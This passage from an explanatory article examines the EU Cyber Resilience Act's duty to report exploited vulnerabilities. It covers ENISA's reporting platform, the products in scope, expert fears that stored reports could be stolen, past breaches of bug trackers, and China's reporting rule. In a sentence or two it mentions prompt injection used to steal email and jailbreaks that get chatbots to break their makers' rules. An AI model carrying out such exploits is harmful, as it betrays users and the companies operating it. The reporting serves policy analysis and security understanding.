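During these delays, fewer national teams have the report, but ENISA still receives it. A separate exception limits what ENISA sees of the 72-hour notification. To invoke the exception, the company must state that the attacks are confined to one country, that sharing the information would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing it would create an imminent high security risk. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack, and that the company has invoked the exception.

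Even this may not stop an intruder from reading the full report, because the company still files it through ENISA's platform. The risk depends largely on whether the platform encrypts such reports so that only the national team can read them, which ENISA doesn't explain in its FAQ.

### Which AI products count

The Act covers software and hardware that companies supply commercially, along with any remote processing that a product needs to work and that its maker designed or commissioned. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that standalone cloud services generally fall outside it. Applied to AI, a plain reading gives these results:

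| Product | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot available only through a website | Generally not |
| A phone app for a company's own chatbot | Yes, including the servers the app needs |
| An app that uses another company's hosted model | The app is covered, but the other company's model service generally isn't |
| A free library from volunteers, such as Quillnet | No, unless they monetise it |
| A commercial product that contains Quillnet | Yes |
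| A model that people download | Unclear for the model file alone |

The last case is unclear because the Act defines software as computer code, while a model file may contain little except numbers. Foundations and other organisations that support open-source software for commercial use will have to report from 11 December 2027, to the extent that they help develop the software.

The Quillnet overflow wouldn't trigger a report while only the researcher and the maintainer had used it. A recital, or explanatory passage, in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* exempts flaws found through good-faith testing. EchoLeak would probably be exempt too, since researchers found it and Microsoft said no customers were affected.

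Ray would be a harder case. The same recital gives weaknesses in "identification and authentication functions" as an example of an exploited vulnerability, so a company in Anyscale's position would struggle to argue that a missing login was only a design choice. Jailbreaks are harder still. Using a prompt injection to steal someone's email clearly exploits a system without permission, but it's debatable whether getting a chatbot to break its maker's rules exploits a vulnerability in the Act's sense.

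### The first months

The platform opened on the day the reporting duty began. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the platform had no programming interface, so a company with several flaws to report had to type each one into a web form. The platform was available only in English, and researchers couldn't use it to make voluntary reports.

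The platform also showed companies the wrong 72-hour deadline. In October, ENISA explained that it counted 48 hours from the early warning instead of 72 hours from when the company became aware of the attack. A company that sent its warning two hours after becoming aware would see a deadline at hour 50 and might rush. A company that sent it late, at hour 30, would see a deadline at hour 78, six hours after the legal limit. ENISA promised to correct the calculation in a future release. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, an upgrade followed on 4 November, but the page doesn't list what changed.

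If the platform is unavailable, ENISA tells companies to file once it returns, and to contact their national team directly if the matter is urgent. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu points out that nothing in the Act pauses the deadlines during an outage.

The platform could also receive false reports. Someone who claims to represent a company can submit up to 20 notifications before a national team has to verify the connection. This lets a real company report an attack without waiting for verification, but an impostor could use it to waste the teams' time. The teams can invalidate false reports, which don't automatically become public records.

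Neither ENISA's October FAQ nor its November page gives the number of reports received, so outsiders can't tell how many unpatched flaws the platform holds. On 5 November, after a wave of cyberattacks, EU authorities reminded makers of their duty to report, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). The reminder doesn't show whether anyone had used the platform to report those attacks. ENISA must produce its first report on trends by September 2028.

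### The experts' objection

In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, dozens of security experts sent EU negotiators an open letter opposing the 24-hour rule. They argued that it would give many government agencies a running list of software with unpatched flaws, that spies and criminals would try to steal the list, and that governments might use it for their own surveillance. They also feared that companies would become less willing to work with researchers if each discovery could lead to a report to the government.

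They wanted the rule removed. If it stayed, they asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks, an exemption for good-faith research, and a reporting period that began only once a fix was public.

The negotiators accepted the research exemption but kept the early deadline. They also added the permitted delays and required ENISA to protect the platform, tell the national teams and the Commission about any breach, and share unpatched flaws only with people who need to know. Articles 14 to 17, which govern reporting, do not ban intelligence use.

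There is a good argument for reporting a flaw before a fix exists. Attackers are already using it, and a national team that knows about it can warn hospitals or power companies to disconnect the affected product or watch for signs of a break-in until a fix arrives.

The 72-hour notification is also less useful to a thief than a typical bug report, because it doesn't have to include a working attack or the faulty line of code. But an attacker can learn where to look from even a general description, and AI makes the remaining search easier. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), which covers ENISA's latest assessment, predicts that advanced models will cut the time needed to find a flaw from days to hours. Many other attackers could then exploit a flaw that one spy agency had used against a few targets.

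### Three thefts of private reports

Attackers have targeted stores like this before. In September 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that an intruder had been reading confidential entries in its bug tracker. A user with special access had reused his password on another website, and the intruder got it from a breach there. Mozilla confirmed that the access dated back to September 2014 and found signs that it had begun a year earlier.

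The intruder read 185 private entries, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those when the intruder saw them. The other ten were still open, and three stayed open for more than four months afterwards. Mozilla knew of one that someone had used to collect private files from Firefox users, and it fixed that flaw in August 2015.

Microsoft had a similar breach in 2013 but didn't disclose what the intruders had accessed. Reuters reported in October 2017, citing five former employees, that a skilled hacking group had broken into the company's internal database of unfixed flaws, including some in Windows. Microsoft compared the stolen information with attacks on other organisations and found no evidence that anyone had used it. Some of the former employees thought the company had too little data to be sure.

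In 2022 an employee of HackerOne, the bug bounty company, copied confidential vulnerability reports that the employee had permission to read, and sent them to HackerOne's customers under another name to collect rewards. HackerOne found that the employee had contacted seven customers in less than three months. It learned of the scheme only after one of them complained about a threatening message.

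These cases support the experts' claim that private reports attract thieves, although only the Mozilla theft is confirmed to have led to an attack on users. The platform requires company representatives to log in with a second factor as well as a password, which would make a theft like Mozilla's harder. But these representatives can see only their own company's reports, so accounts belonging to ENISA and national teams are more valuable to a thief. A second factor also wouldn't stop a dishonest employee like the one at HackerOne.

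ENISA had national teams and others test the platform before launch. AISLE (2026), the company whose tools found many of curl's flaws, reviewed the code with AI and announced that it had "secured" the platform. AISLE sells this service, and its announcement doesn't give the number or severity of the flaws the company found. Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief operating officer, thanked the company for its review but did not say it had secured the platform.

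The rule that lets national teams stop sharing after a breach helps only once someone notices the breach, and Mozilla's intruder had access for at least a year. Signed records and append-only logs would have helped expose CNNVD's altered dates, but they don't protect against someone who only reads reports. Better validation doesn't either, because accurate reports are more useful to a thief than false ones.

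Sharing a report makes a leak more likely. If 28 organisations hold a report and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99<sup>28</sup>, or about 25%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why permission to send only part of a report matters. FLARE-AI avoids a central store by keeping no copy by default, though each developer that receives a report must still protect its own copy.

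### China's 48-hour rule

The experts also feared that governments would use the reports themselves. The closest comparison is China, where since 1 September 2021 makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rule applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw, so it covers many more undisclosed flaws than the EU's. It also forbids giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

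The rule requires the ministry to share its reports with CNCERT/CC, China's national incident response centre. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how the reports can pass from there to an office of the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence agency behind CNNVD. The evidence that the agency can obtain the reports is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that Chinese hackers used any particular report.

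In its 2022 annual security report, Microsoft wrote that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, likely as a result of the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but those hackers could also have found more flaws themselves or bought them.

The EU's rule limits what a spy agency could learn, because it covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting. There is also no public evidence that a European government has misused a report from the platform. But the Act leaves national security to member states, and the exception for a country's "essential interests" could mean that one national team holds details that ENISA and the other teams lack. The ban that the experts requested would be difficult to enforce in secret services, but under it a national team would clearly break the law by giving a company's report to colleagues who wanted to use the flaw.
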